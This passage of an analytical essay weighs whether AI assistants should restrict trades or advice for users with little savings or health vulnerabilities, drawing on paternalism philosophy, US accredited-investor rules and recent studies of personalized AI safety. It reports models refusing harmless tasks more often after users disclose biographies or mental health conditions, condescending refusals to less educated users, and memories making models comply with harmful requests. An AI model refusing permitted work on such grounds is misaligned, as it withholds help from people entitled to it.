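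Researchers have studied the 43% mortgage threshold more carefully than the other four rules. They found that many people borrowed less or not at all, with little sign of fewer defaults. The evidence on gambling checks so far is about whether operators can get the data. So there is no good evidence yet that fitting a limit to one person's finances prevents more harm than a flat limit would.

Flat limits are also easiest to defend when they forbid something of little value. Few people lose anything important if they can't stake £6 on a slot machine, even if they could afford it. A mortgage can be worth a great deal to a family, so wrongly refusing one does much more harm. A flat cap on an assistant's power to trade options is closer to the slot machine limit, while a flat refusal to discuss debt or medication would be closer to wrongly refusing a mortgage.

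Researchers could fill one of the gaps fairly cheaply in Britain, where a slots customer's limit rises from £2 to £5 on their 25th birthday. They could compare customers just before and just after that birthday, much as DeFusco and colleagues compared loans on either side of 43%. If losses and signs of harm jump at 25, the lower limit was probably protecting people. Operators already hold the dates of birth and betting records, but they can't see what a 24-year-old bets on an illegal site, so the researchers would also need bank records.

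## Is it paternalistic to allow less to people who can afford to lose less?

Suppose that limits fitted to each person's finances did protect people better than flat ones. Ana could still object that the money is hers. She used to trade options, she knows they can expire worthless, and she is asking for something legal that the assistant would do for Ben. The argument for allowing her less goes like this:

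1. Losing $2,000 would harm Ana more than it would harm Ben.
2. An assistant should do more to protect a user from a larger harm.
3. Allowing Ana less would protect her, and would cost her less than the harm it prevents.
4. Ana's informed wish to go ahead does not outweigh the reason to protect her.
5. Therefore, the assistant should allow Ana less than it allows Ben.

Premise 1 is fairly safe if Ana and Ben are alike apart from their savings. Premise 2 is plausible too, but an assistant can explain the risks to Ana better or check her plan more carefully without doing less of what she asks.

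Premise 3 can fail even if only Ana's interests count. RPC pointed out that the UK's guidance on capacity for loss did not discuss customers who can't bear much risk but need to take more of it to reach their goals. Suppose Ana has $3,000 and will lose her flat on Friday unless she pays $5,000 in overdue rent. A trade has a 40% chance of turning $2,000 into $4,000, and otherwise she loses the $2,000. The average return is only $1,600, so the trade is a bad bet for Ben. It gives Ana a 40% chance of keeping her home, but if it fails she will face eviction with $1,000 instead of $3,000. An assistant should first help her ask for a payment plan or emergency aid. If she has already tried both, refusing the trade because she is poor might take away her best chance of keeping her home.

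Such cases are probably rare. The charge of paternalism is mainly about premise 4, and it applies even when Ana's trade is a bad idea.

### When is a choice Ana's own?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it lacks their consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will benefit them. If an assistant refuses Ana's trade purely for her own good, the refusal clearly meets the last two conditions.

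It is less clear that a refusal interferes with Ana's liberty, because she can still go to a broker. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what freedom the child lost. Ana likewise has no obvious right to make a company trade for her. But she pays the same subscription as Ben, and if people come to do most of their banking through assistants, a refusal will have much the same effect as a ban.

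A law that stopped AI companies from trading for people with low savings would restrict the companies, but it could still be paternalistic towards Ana. The encyclopedia calls this "impure" paternalism. Its example is a ban on cigarette manufacturing that is meant to protect smokers, who have consented to the risk. So suitability rules can be paternalistic even though most of them restrict firms rather than customers.

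John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. But he thought a bystander may grab someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the bystander should let them go.

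The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception into what he called soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice is not really the person's own, for example because of ignorance, pressure or severe confusion, or briefly to find out whether it is. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's earlier formula, under which the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when it needs to step in temporarily to check. Hard paternalism also protects people from choices that are informed and voluntary.

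If Ben thinks he can always get his $2,000 back, he is like the man on the bridge, and an assistant may pause to tell him that he might not. Ana already knows the risk, and having little money doesn't make her ignorant or confused, so refusing her because her savings are small is hard paternalism.

She can still choose between bad options, and a refusal would leave her with one fewer, even if poverty makes her choice less voluntary by limiting her alternatives.

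The refusal may still be justified even if it is hard paternalism. Arneson later argued in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best ones and that they all fail. Many countries make adults wear seatbelts whether they want to or not. Another defence is that a restriction now can protect a person's freedom later. Mill used this reasoning to argue that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery. The defence has some force when a loss would be ruinous, since Ana would have fewer choices for years if she lost her home. It has much less force if she has a steady salary and could rebuild her savings within a year.

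Seatbelts are also an unusually easy case, because they hardly burden the wearer and excellent evidence shows that they save lives. No comparable evidence supports limits based on a person's savings.

### Does a riskier decision require more competence?

A soft paternalist could still take Ana's savings into account by requiring stronger proof that she understands a decision when more is at stake. Doctors and lawyers have argued about this idea since the 1980s, because someone else may make treatment decisions for patients who lack the mental capacity to make them.

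*Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) gives an example very close to that of Ana and Ben. Two people recovering from head injuries each want to make a risky investment, one with a tiny fraction of his savings and the other with nearly everything. Should an assessor hold both to the same standard?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1986 that the more harm a decision is expected to cause, the more decision-making ability a person should have to show before an assessor lets the decision stand. This became known as the sliding scale. They reasoned that an assessor can mistakenly overrule a competent person or let an incompetent one come to harm, and that the second mistake becomes worse relative to the first as the possible harm grows.

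Mark Wicclair, a bioethicist, objected in 1991 that the sliding scale gives doctors too much power. If refusing a treatment is dangerous and accepting it is safe, a patient could be competent to accept it but not to refuse it, even though both choices require understanding the same facts. Wicclair also warned that doctors who favour paternalism could set the standard for competence "arbitrarily and unattainably high". The promise never to overrule a competent patient would then mean very little. The legal scholar Elyn Saks added that, under the sliding scale, the assessor decides what counts as harm.

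*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists, shows how the scale can work in practice. An assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech and language therapist then clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. The two assessors might have disagreed anyway, but the case suggests that a patient can gain or lose authority over her meals when the estimated risk changes, without any change in her mental state.

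Brock replied that accepting and refusing a treatment involve different reasoning, so a patient could do one competently and the other badly. He also said that a doctor would need evidence beyond a patient's disagreement to call the patient incompetent. Govert den Hartogh argued that a single high standard for everyone would be worse, because doctors would have to test patients whose competence nobody had reason to doubt. Roberts (2018) saw the scale as a protection against paternalism, because people gain a right to be left alone once they demonstrate enough competence for the risk involved.

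These replies work only if some level of understanding is enough for any decision, however risky. If Ana can explain what she might lose, how likely she is to lose it and how she would then pay her rent, the assistant has nothing important left to test. If it still refused her, it would be doing what Wicclair feared.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications. Of these, 22 supported a sliding scale, in which the required level of ability rises with the risk. Another 12 rejected the scale but supported requiring assessors to have more evidence or confidence when the stakes are high. Much of the disagreement was about what "competence" means. Of the 17 publications that defined it partly by a person's circumstances, 16 supported the sliding scale, compared with none of the nine that defined it purely by a person's abilities.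 The totals are therefore weak evidence about which side is right, but 34 of the 41 publications let risk affect the assessment in some way.

Shipsides and colleagues find a good compromise in English law. They argue that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets one standard for everyone but requires people to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their own decision. The investor who would stake nearly everything has more to understand, such as how he would pay for his future care. An assessor should also check more carefully when the risk is high. The Act says that nobody lacks capacity "merely" because they make an unwise decision.

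An AI assistant could copy this approach. It has good reason to ask Ana whether she has thought about next month's rent, because her trade puts two thirds of her savings at risk. It can skip that question with Ben, whose trade risks less than one percent of his. Capacity for loss would then affect how carefully the assistant checks a decision, but Ana would still decide whether to make the trade.

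The assistant should check Ana's understanding just as carefully when she agrees with it. If it suggests a risky trade and she says yes, she may understand the trade no better than if it had been her own idea. An assistant that asked questions only when she rejected its advice would treat disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

### Could an assistant know enough to protect her?

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a way to protect people who make mistakes without doing much harm to those who don't. They called it asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes their test if

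*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + ΔΠ > 0.

Here *p* is the share of people making a mistake, *B* is the benefit to each of them, *C* is the cost to each of the others, *I* is the cost of running the policy, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

This example leaves out the last two terms and uses invented numbers for users with low savings who ask an assistant to trade options. Suppose each mistaken user would lose $600, and a one-day delay would make half of them change their minds, saving mistaken users an average of $300 each. If the delay costs each of the others $10, it is worthwhile when more than 3.2% of users are mistaken. A refusal saves each mistaken user the full $600, assuming they don't trade elsewhere. But it costs the others much more, say $200 each, because they lose a trade they had good reason to want, so it is worthwhile only if more than 25% of users are mistaken.

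Low savings reduce this threshold only to the extent that they make large losses hurt a user more than equal gains would help. If every dollar matters twice as much to Ana as to the average user, the harm from a mistaken trade and the value of a good one both double, so the threshold for people like her stays at 25%.

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that policymakers can't get the information they need for such calculations. They would have to know what people truly want, how large each bias is, how biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, how people would respond to being protected, and how much they differ in all these respects.

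A serious difficulty is that biases can offset each other. Rizzo and Whitman describe smokers who care too little about their future health but also overestimate the dangers of smoking. These smokers might smoke too little by their own standards. Ana could similarly be overconfident about picking options and too frightened of losing money. An assistant that corrected only her overconfidence could make her decisions worse.

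Judging a person's self-control also requires context. Someone who eats dessert only on special occasions will look greedy to an observer who sees them only then. Ana may have saved carefully for two years and decided that this $2,000 is the one sum she is willing to gamble, but in a single conversation the assistant would see only the gamble.

Rizzo and Whitman also worry that protection weakens self-control. They cite an experiment in which researchers offered students a test of their mental abilities at an inconvenient hour. Students who were not paid to take the test talked themselves into valuing it more, while paid students did not. The paper also claims that people who rely on outside control in one part of life lose self-control in others, but this claim has weaker support. It is based on research suggesting that self-control runs down with use, and when Hagger, Chatzisarantis and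 colleagues (2016) repeated a standard experiment of this kind in 23 laboratories, they found almost no effect.

An AI assistant can adapt to differences between people better than the legislators Rizzo and Whitman had in mind. Their example was a tax on potato chips, which has to be the same for everyone even though people's self-control differs. They accepted that an individual tax would be better in principle but dismissed it as impractical. An assistant can ask Ana about her plans and respond to her answers, but it would still have trouble telling a mistake from an unusual preference.

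*Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, replies that experts make better decisions than laypeople even when they have similar biases. But the financial advisers in Canada who put their own savings into expensive funds are a reason to doubt that this is true of decisions about money. An assistant could also know far more than Ana about options but less than she does about how she would feel after losing $2,000.

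The lack of knowledge is a much stronger objection to refusals than to warnings. A mistaken warning wastes a few seconds of Ana's time, and she can ignore it. Sunstein notes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who favour "nudges", which steer a choice without removing any options, think that someone who rejects a nudge may well have good reasons.

### The American rule that favours the wealthy

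For more than forty years, US securities law has limited which investments people with less money can buy. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish detailed financial information. American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition* explains that companies making private offerings don't have to. The SEC restricts who can buy into these offerings, and most are open mainly to "accredited investors". Individuals usually qualify through an income above $200,000, or $300,000 with a spouse, or through a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home.

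The $200,000 and $1 million thresholds have not changed since 1982, while prices have more than tripled, so many more people now qualify. SEC staff estimated that 1.8% of US households met the thresholds in 1983 and 18.5% did in 2022. This tenfold increase happened without regulators deciding that more households could bear these losses.

#### Wealth as a measure of skill

Critics complain that the rule treats wealth as a sign of investing skill and keeps poorer people out of good investments. In late 2019, SEC commissioner Elad Roisman called wealth a "crude measure" of people's ability to make investment decisions, according to Cryptonewz (2020). He asked whether anyone had considered that only the richest Americans would have access to the investments with the most room to grow. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins supports public companies and the Invest Act* quotes the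 SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that financial sophistication "can scarcely be measured by income or net worth alone".

The critics are right that wealth is a poor measure of skill. Ben inherited his money and has never bought a share. Their complaint about lost returns is weaker, because it depends on newcomers being offered good deals. The most promising start-ups can usually raise money from professional investors, so those that seek $2,000 from strangers may be the ones professionals turned down.

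Robinhood had already complained of such barriers in its dispute with Massachusetts. In 2022, when FINRA asked for comments on its rules for options and complex products, the company made a related argument against tighter limits on access to options. Unlike start-up shares, options can also serve as insurance. If Ana held $3,000 in shares, she could buy an option that let her sell them at a fixed price if the market fell. She needs that protection more than Ben does, but a ban on options for people with low savings would block it along with riskier trades.

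#### Wealth as a measure of what people can lose

The wealth test in the accredited-investor rule is best defended as a measure of who can absorb a loss, rather than who has skill, but it is a poor measure. A retired couple with $1.1 million in pension savings qualify and can put it all into one company, even though they may need all of it to live on. Ben, with $300,000, can't invest even $2,000, which he would barely miss.

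A cap on the amount invested would fit this defence better. The SEC already uses one for crowdfunding, in which small companies sell shares to the public through registered websites. If a non-accredited investor's income or net worth is below $124,000, they can invest up to 5% of the larger figure over twelve months, or $2,500 if that is more. The table assumes that Ana and Ben each earn $40,000 a year.

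| Rule | Ana, $3,000 in savings | Ben, $300,000 in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income or wealth threshold | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Proposed knowledge exam | Could invest everything after passing | Could invest everything after passing |
| Crowdfunding cap | $2,500, or 83% of her savings | $15,000, or 5% of his savings |

The cap works well for Ben but hardly protects Ana, because it never falls below $2,500. Even without that minimum she could invest $2,000, since the cap would be 5% of her income, which is more than 5% of her savings. A cap strict enough to protect her savings, such as 5% of them, would let her invest only $150, and few companies would want to accept so little. A rule that followed capacity for loss would therefore exclude many poor people in practice.

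#### From wealth to exams

Reformers have mostly tried to add tests of knowledge. The SEC proposed new categories of accredited investor in December 2019, and the following year it began to admit holders of certain securities licences regardless of wealth. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 302 to 123 for the INVEST Act, which would also count education and experience (Taft, *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*).

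On September 30, 2026, the SEC proposed letting people qualify as accredited investors if they pass an exam, are certified financial planners or hold some other credentials (Shaw, 2026, *SEC rule would let investors take exam to qualify as accredited*). Anyone aged 18 or over could take the exam, which would have roughly 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours and cost about $100 (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*). The proposal would also cover certified public accountants, with the support of their professional body (O'Bannon, November 2026, *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors*).

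An exam addresses the complaint that wealth is not skill, but it doesn't measure how much someone can afford to lose. Ana might pass easily and then be free to invest all her savings in one start-up. A soft paternalist would think that is right, because passing the exam shows that she understands the choice. Someone who supported the old rule because it kept people from losing money they needed should be unhappy with the exam, or want a cap alongside it.

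### Is it unfair to treat Ana differently?

Even if an assistant could measure capacity for loss perfectly, users could still object that it treats them unequally. Ana and Ben pay the same price and make the same request, but the assistant helps only the one who is already better off. In the United States, savings also differ greatly by race and age, so a limit based on savings would affect some groups much more than others.

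Defenders can reply that treating people as equals doesn't always mean treating them identically. A doctor gives a smaller dose to a smaller patient, and nobody thinks this is an insult. But the cases differ, because the smaller dose helps the patient get better, as he wants to, while the limit stops Ana from trading when she wants to.

A company could also apply one rule to everyone, for example by letting the assistant trade up to 10% of a user's savings. The assistant could then trade up to $300 of Ana's savings and $30,000 of Ben's, so the richer user would still have a limit a hundred times as high.

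The seriousness of this complaint depends on what Ana loses. If the assistant kept her out of a cheap, diversified fund, it could make her poorer over time, which would be an injustice. It probably would not be unjust to keep her from making weekly bets on short-dated options. The complaint is weakest when the assistant gives poorer users something extra, such as a more careful explanation, and takes nothing away.

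### Reasons that are not about Ana's own good

Providers are responsible for what they do themselves, so a company may have reasons to limit its assistant that don't depend on overruling Ana about her own interests. In medicine, according to *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, the English Court of Appeal made clear in *Burke* that competent adults can't demand a treatment. A patient may refuse surgery, but a surgeon doesn't have to operate just because the patient wants it.

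This reason alone doesn't justify treating Ana and Ben differently. If a company thinks options trading is a bad business for its assistant, it should decline to trade for either of them. Their savings become relevant when the assistant's own mistakes could cause the loss. Ana has accepted the risk that the market will move against her, but that doesn't mean she has accepted the risk that the assistant will misread an expiry date or buy ten contracts instead of one.

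With a mistake like that, the company would harm Ana, so even Mill's principle allows limits to prevent it. A $1,500 error takes half of Ana's savings but only half a percent of Ben's. A company could reasonably give its assistant less discretion over her money than over Ben's, just as movers take more care with a piano than with a box of books. Ana could agree to bear this risk too, but only if the company told her how often its assistant makes mistakes.

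Conflicts of interest are another good reason for limits. If a company earns money each time Ana trades, it shouldn't let its assistant talk her into trading more. A rule against this protects her from the company rather than from herself. The rule applies equally to Ben, although people who badly need money may be easier to persuade. It doesn't justify refusing a trade that was Ana's own idea.

Finally, Ana may not be the only person who would bear the loss. Mill thought society could punish a man who squandered his money and then failed to support his family, though only for neglecting his family. If Ana mentions that the $2,000 is for her son's medicine, the assistant has a reason to refuse that isn't paternalistic.

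This reason needs to be specific. Almost anyone's losses can affect someone else, if only the taxpayers who fund welfare payments. If such distant effects were enough, poor people would need permission for many ordinary decisions. An assistant shouldn't assume that Ana has children, or search her messages to find out.

### A warning, a delay or a refusal

A warning is easy to justify, because a user who already knows what it says loses only a few seconds. Ana's low savings are reason enough to tell her that the trade could cost her two thirds of them, and that if she trades weekly, trading costs could use up most of the account even if her predictions are no worse than average. The assistant should give Ben a different warning, about how options work.

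The assistant should delay a trade only if it has some doubt about whether the choice is informed and voluntary. The size of the stake relative to Ana's savings justifies a question or two before the first trade, and a sign that someone is pressuring her would justify a longer pause. The delay should end once the assistant has its answer. If Ana explains the risks correctly and the assistant makes her wait another day anyway, it is no longer checking whether her choice is informed and voluntary.

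Refusal needs the strongest reasons, and whether it is justified depends on what the assistant would refuse. Ana asked it to "keep trading", which would let it choose the trades and expose her repeatedly to its mistakes. The company can decline that without judging what is good for her, and offer to let her approve each trade instead. If she then names one contract and a price and shows that she understands the risk, and nobody else depends on the money, her low savings alone don't justify refusing an order that the assistant would place for Ben.

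## Do AI answers need to differ from one user to another?

Ana's options order asks an assistant to act, but most people use assistants for information and advice. Refusing to advise achieves less than refusing to act, because someone who gets no answer about debt or diet can still borrow or fast, only without the assistant's help. Recent research gives fairly good evidence that the same answer can be safe for some people and dangerous for others, so advice should often differ between users. There is much less evidence that assistants should answer fewer questions from vulnerable people.

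### One answer, rated for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance, covering four themes in each field with six questions per theme. The financial themes included managing debt and buying a home. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the questions without any information about the person asking.

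The researchers then recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, who invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each theme. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few people to turn to. Each profile contained 14 facts, and the researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme.

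Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, judged the answers with and without the profiles. It estimated how likely each answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well the answer guarded against it, then rated the answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

Without a profile, the answers had an average rating of about 5, or "safe". For people with low vulnerability, the rating stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. For people with medium vulnerability, it stayed about the same for financial advice and fell to 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable people, it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both fields and for all three models.

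Users might avoid this problem by describing themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five facts from each profile to the questions. They took these either from a list of the facts professionals considered most important for safe advice or from a list of those regular users of AI models said they would be most likely to mention. Which list they used made no significant difference. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so users seem to have a good idea of what is relevant.

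Including five of the extra facts in the question raised the rating for highly vulnerable users only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the rating the judge gave when it didn't have the profile.

No human experts checked the judge's ratings, and three profiles per level can't represent everyone who might ask about debt. The users also reported only what they would share, which may differ from what they would type.

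Another problem with the rating scale is that a judge that considers the severity of harm will tend to rate answers to vulnerable people lower, because the same mistake hurts them more. Advice about Ana's last $3,000 could score worse than identical advice to Ben even if nobody could write a better answer for her. The fall from 5 to 3 is therefore evidence that the same answer carries more risk for some people, but it doesn't measure how much of that risk a better answer would remove. The gain of almost one point from adding facts is a better guide, since the models could change their answers in response. Researchers could estimate how much further the models could improve by having experts write answers for the same people and rating those too.

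### What the judge found in real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same rating method to real users' conversations. They paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated between 21% and 26% of the conversations in each country as high-risk (3 or below) when it knew nothing else about the user.

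For 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. The researchers collected those facts into a profile and had the judge use it to rate the answers again. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four of the conversations that had looked acceptable without the profile became high-risk.

Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fitness had looked like one of the safest subjects, but adding the profiles raised the share of advice rated high-risk from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country. A plan that includes heavy lifting is ordinary advice for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who has had surgery.

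The profiles sometimes made an answer look safer. Between 6% and 10% of the conversations first rated high-risk lost that rating, usually because the user wasn't exposed to the danger the judge had assumed. An assistant that knew the same facts could give some people plainer advice with fewer warnings.

An AI judge estimated these risks, and the study did not observe whether anyone came to harm. The conversations with a profile were also riskier than average to begin with. ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier chat when it answered, although in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the important fact.

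Many of the bad answers could have been fixed without personal information about the user. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the situation was. ChatGPT advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease, which would be bad advice for any parent. A company should correct errors like this before it builds elaborate user profiles.

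Newer models were not reliably safer. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. But the sample had at most 282 GPT-5.2 conversations per country, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the model from changes in how people used it. A fairer comparison would ask old and new models the same questions.

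### Is refusing the only safe answer?

An earlier benchmark, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested what models do when they have the user's profile from the start. It paired 157 profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, with requests that would be harmless from most people. In one example, someone asks how long a person can go without eating. The usual answer, that a healthy adult with water might survive for a month or two, could encourage someone with anorexia.

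The benchmark defines a model's safety score as the percentage of these requests that it refuses. The average across 18 models was 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the requests in a comparison set, where the user was healthy and had no criminal record.

As a remedy, the researchers divided the task into two steps. The model first listed what it should avoid telling this particular user, then answered with that list available. Across the 15 general-purpose models tested this way, the average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, with only a small loss of helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, though a few models did worse than before. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the two-step method adds little computation and could be tried on any model.

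The benchmark counts only refusals as safe, which is a serious flaw. Suppose an assistant told the person with anorexia that survival figures for healthy adults don't apply to someone already undernourished, and asked how they had been eating lately. The benchmark would count that answer as a failure, even though it may well be the most protective one available.

The shopping examples are harder to defend. Under the benchmark, an assistant should refuse when a pregnant user orders beer, or when a user with depression orders the ingredients for a margarita. The beer might be for guests, and many adults with depression drink legally and moderately. Refusing the order because of a diagnosis would be hard paternalism, with much weaker justification than refusing a trade that risks two thirds of Ana's savings. Users would also learn to hide their diagnoses, so the assistant couldn't take them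 into account when they mattered.

#### When the danger is to other people

Another example in the benchmark is a user with a criminal record for arson who asks how to start a fire quickly. Refusing would mainly protect other people, so it wouldn't be paternalistic, and the user's own capacity to bear harm is irrelevant. The objections are that refusing is unfair to someone who served a sentence years ago and may be going camping, and that it does little good because the instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

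The benchmark's overall score combines such cases with the ones about protecting the user. On average, models refused 42.7% of requests in the illegal and unethical activity category, but only 16.7% of those involving mental health risks and 10.3% of those involving physical health risks. The overall average of 18.6% therefore poorly reflects how the models treated vulnerable users, even if refusal is the right test.

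### What models do with personal facts

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, assessed the content of the answers instead of counting refusals. They took 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community and tested them on three recent models that anyone can download: GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They asked each question alone and with 16 short user profiles, which varied in race, gender, body size and whether the user mentioned an eating disorder. Claude rated the answers for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating or helping the user conceal symptoms.

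When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, the models' average safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models refused in only 0.04% of responses, so they became safer by changing what they wrote. This is good evidence that an assistant can protect someone without refusing to answer.

The models were much worse at recognizing hints. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the question had no profile attached, even though the posts often contained slang specific to eating disorder communities. People with eating disorders may not recognize that they are ill, so an assistant that relies on them to disclose a diagnosis will miss many of them.

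The extra protection was also uneven. Answers scored about 15 points higher for profiles with a low body mass index (weight relative to height) than for those with a high one, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. Answers were also safer for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users, though these gaps were generally under five points. The pattern matches the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, White women, and it could mean that a heavier person with the same illness gets ordinary diet tips.

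One clinician checked a sample of the answers and gave the same rating as the AI judge 74% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge usually rated the answer as safer. The judge's input also included the profiles, so its ratings may rest on some of the same assumptions about who is at risk as the models' answers.

#### Worse answers and more refusals

Personal facts about a user can also make answers worse for no good reason. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user attached. The correct answers did not depend on the biography, but all three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when it described someone with little formal education or a non-native English speaker.

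An early version of Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and not a native speaker, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. The model treated a fact about the user as a reason to doubt that they could handle the answer. The biographies were somewhat exaggerated and the models are now old, but it is easy to imagine a newer system making the same mistake.

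Newer models have also refused more after a user disclosed something sensitive. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave several models malicious tasks and their harmless counterparts to carry out with software tools. Before the task, the user's message gave no biography, a plain one about an office job and a love of movies, or the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

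| Model | Harmless tasks refused, no biography | With a plain biography | With the disclosure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the increase for Opus came from the plain biography, which contained nothing sensitive. Adding the disclosure had a modest further effect, which wasn't always statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The harmless tasks were also variants of malicious ones, so these refusal rates are probably much higher than they would be for everyday errands. Still, having a mental health condition doesn't make a harmless task more dangerous, so the user loses help and gains nothing from the extra refusals.

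#### Memories that make a model less careful

Personal facts can also have the opposite effect, making models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless memories of a user's past conversations, about things like hobbies, work and plans, and then sent harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same model without memories. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory software.

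The researchers think this happens because the memories suggest an innocent reason for the request. If a user often goes hiking, a model may treat a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires. In a further test, they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, and found that compliance rose most when the theme matched the subject of the harmful request.

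This is worrying for vulnerable users, because their histories are often full of the subjects on which they most need care. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests about self-harm without memories, and to between 20% and 40% with them. The researchers reduced the overall effect by adding a step in which the model checks whether personal context is making a harmful request seem legitimate.

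Yildirim's results seem to contradict this, since a biography made most models refuse more. Both studies tested DeepSeek's version 3.2, which refused more malicious tasks when given a biography but gave more harmful answers when it had memories. The most likely reason is that the studies gave the models different kinds of information. A love of movies doesn't explain why someone would request a malicious task, but years of hiking stories suggest an innocent reason for a question about fire. The studies also used different requests and measures. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that telling a model more about its user will make it safer, and should test the model with the kind of information it will have in use.

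### Asking before answering

An assistant that lacks an important fact can ask for it, but models seldom do. In a study of text conversations, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring a user's background can make advice systematically risky. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to photographs. In one example, a user shows a model some baklava and asks about having it for lunch, without mentioning a nut allergy.

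The researchers built 5,181 such scenarios, each with a user profile withheld from the model. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5, answered directly 86–99% of the time instead of asking for more information. None of the models averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas. Their scores improved substantially when they received the profile, so the models could often use the missing fact but rarely detected that it was missing. Models designed to reason at length before answering were no better at detecting this.

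The mood of the photograph also affected the answers, more than the mood of the text did. A cheerful picture could make a model less responsive to warning signs in the user's words. Sun and colleagues traced part of the effect to an early stage of processing, where information from the image changes how the model represents the text. They concluded that checking the answer afterwards would be unreliable, and trained a small separate program to examine the question first and decide whether the assistant should ask for more facts.

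In tests, when given one question that needed more information and one that didn't, this program ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. But half the test questions needed more information, and the researchers had designed the scenarios to be risky. In ordinary use, the share would be much smaller. Suppose that 2% of questions need another fact, and that the program catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 questions, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49. Most of the assistant's follow-up questions would then be unnecessary, which is tolerable if each takes a few seconds to answer but annoying if the assistant asks for a medical history.

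### Refusing, warning, asking or changing the advice

Suppose Ben asks whether he can lose weight by eating nothing until dinner each day. This is fairly safe for most healthy adults, but it could cause dangerously low blood sugar if he takes insulin for diabetes.

| Response | If Ben takes insulin | If Ben is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | He may fast anyway, without learning of the danger | He loses harmless advice |
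| Warn that fasting can be dangerous with insulin | He learns of the danger, if he reads the warning | He loses a few seconds |
| Ask about his health and medication | He gets advice for his own case, if he answers truthfully | He answers one question and gets plain advice |
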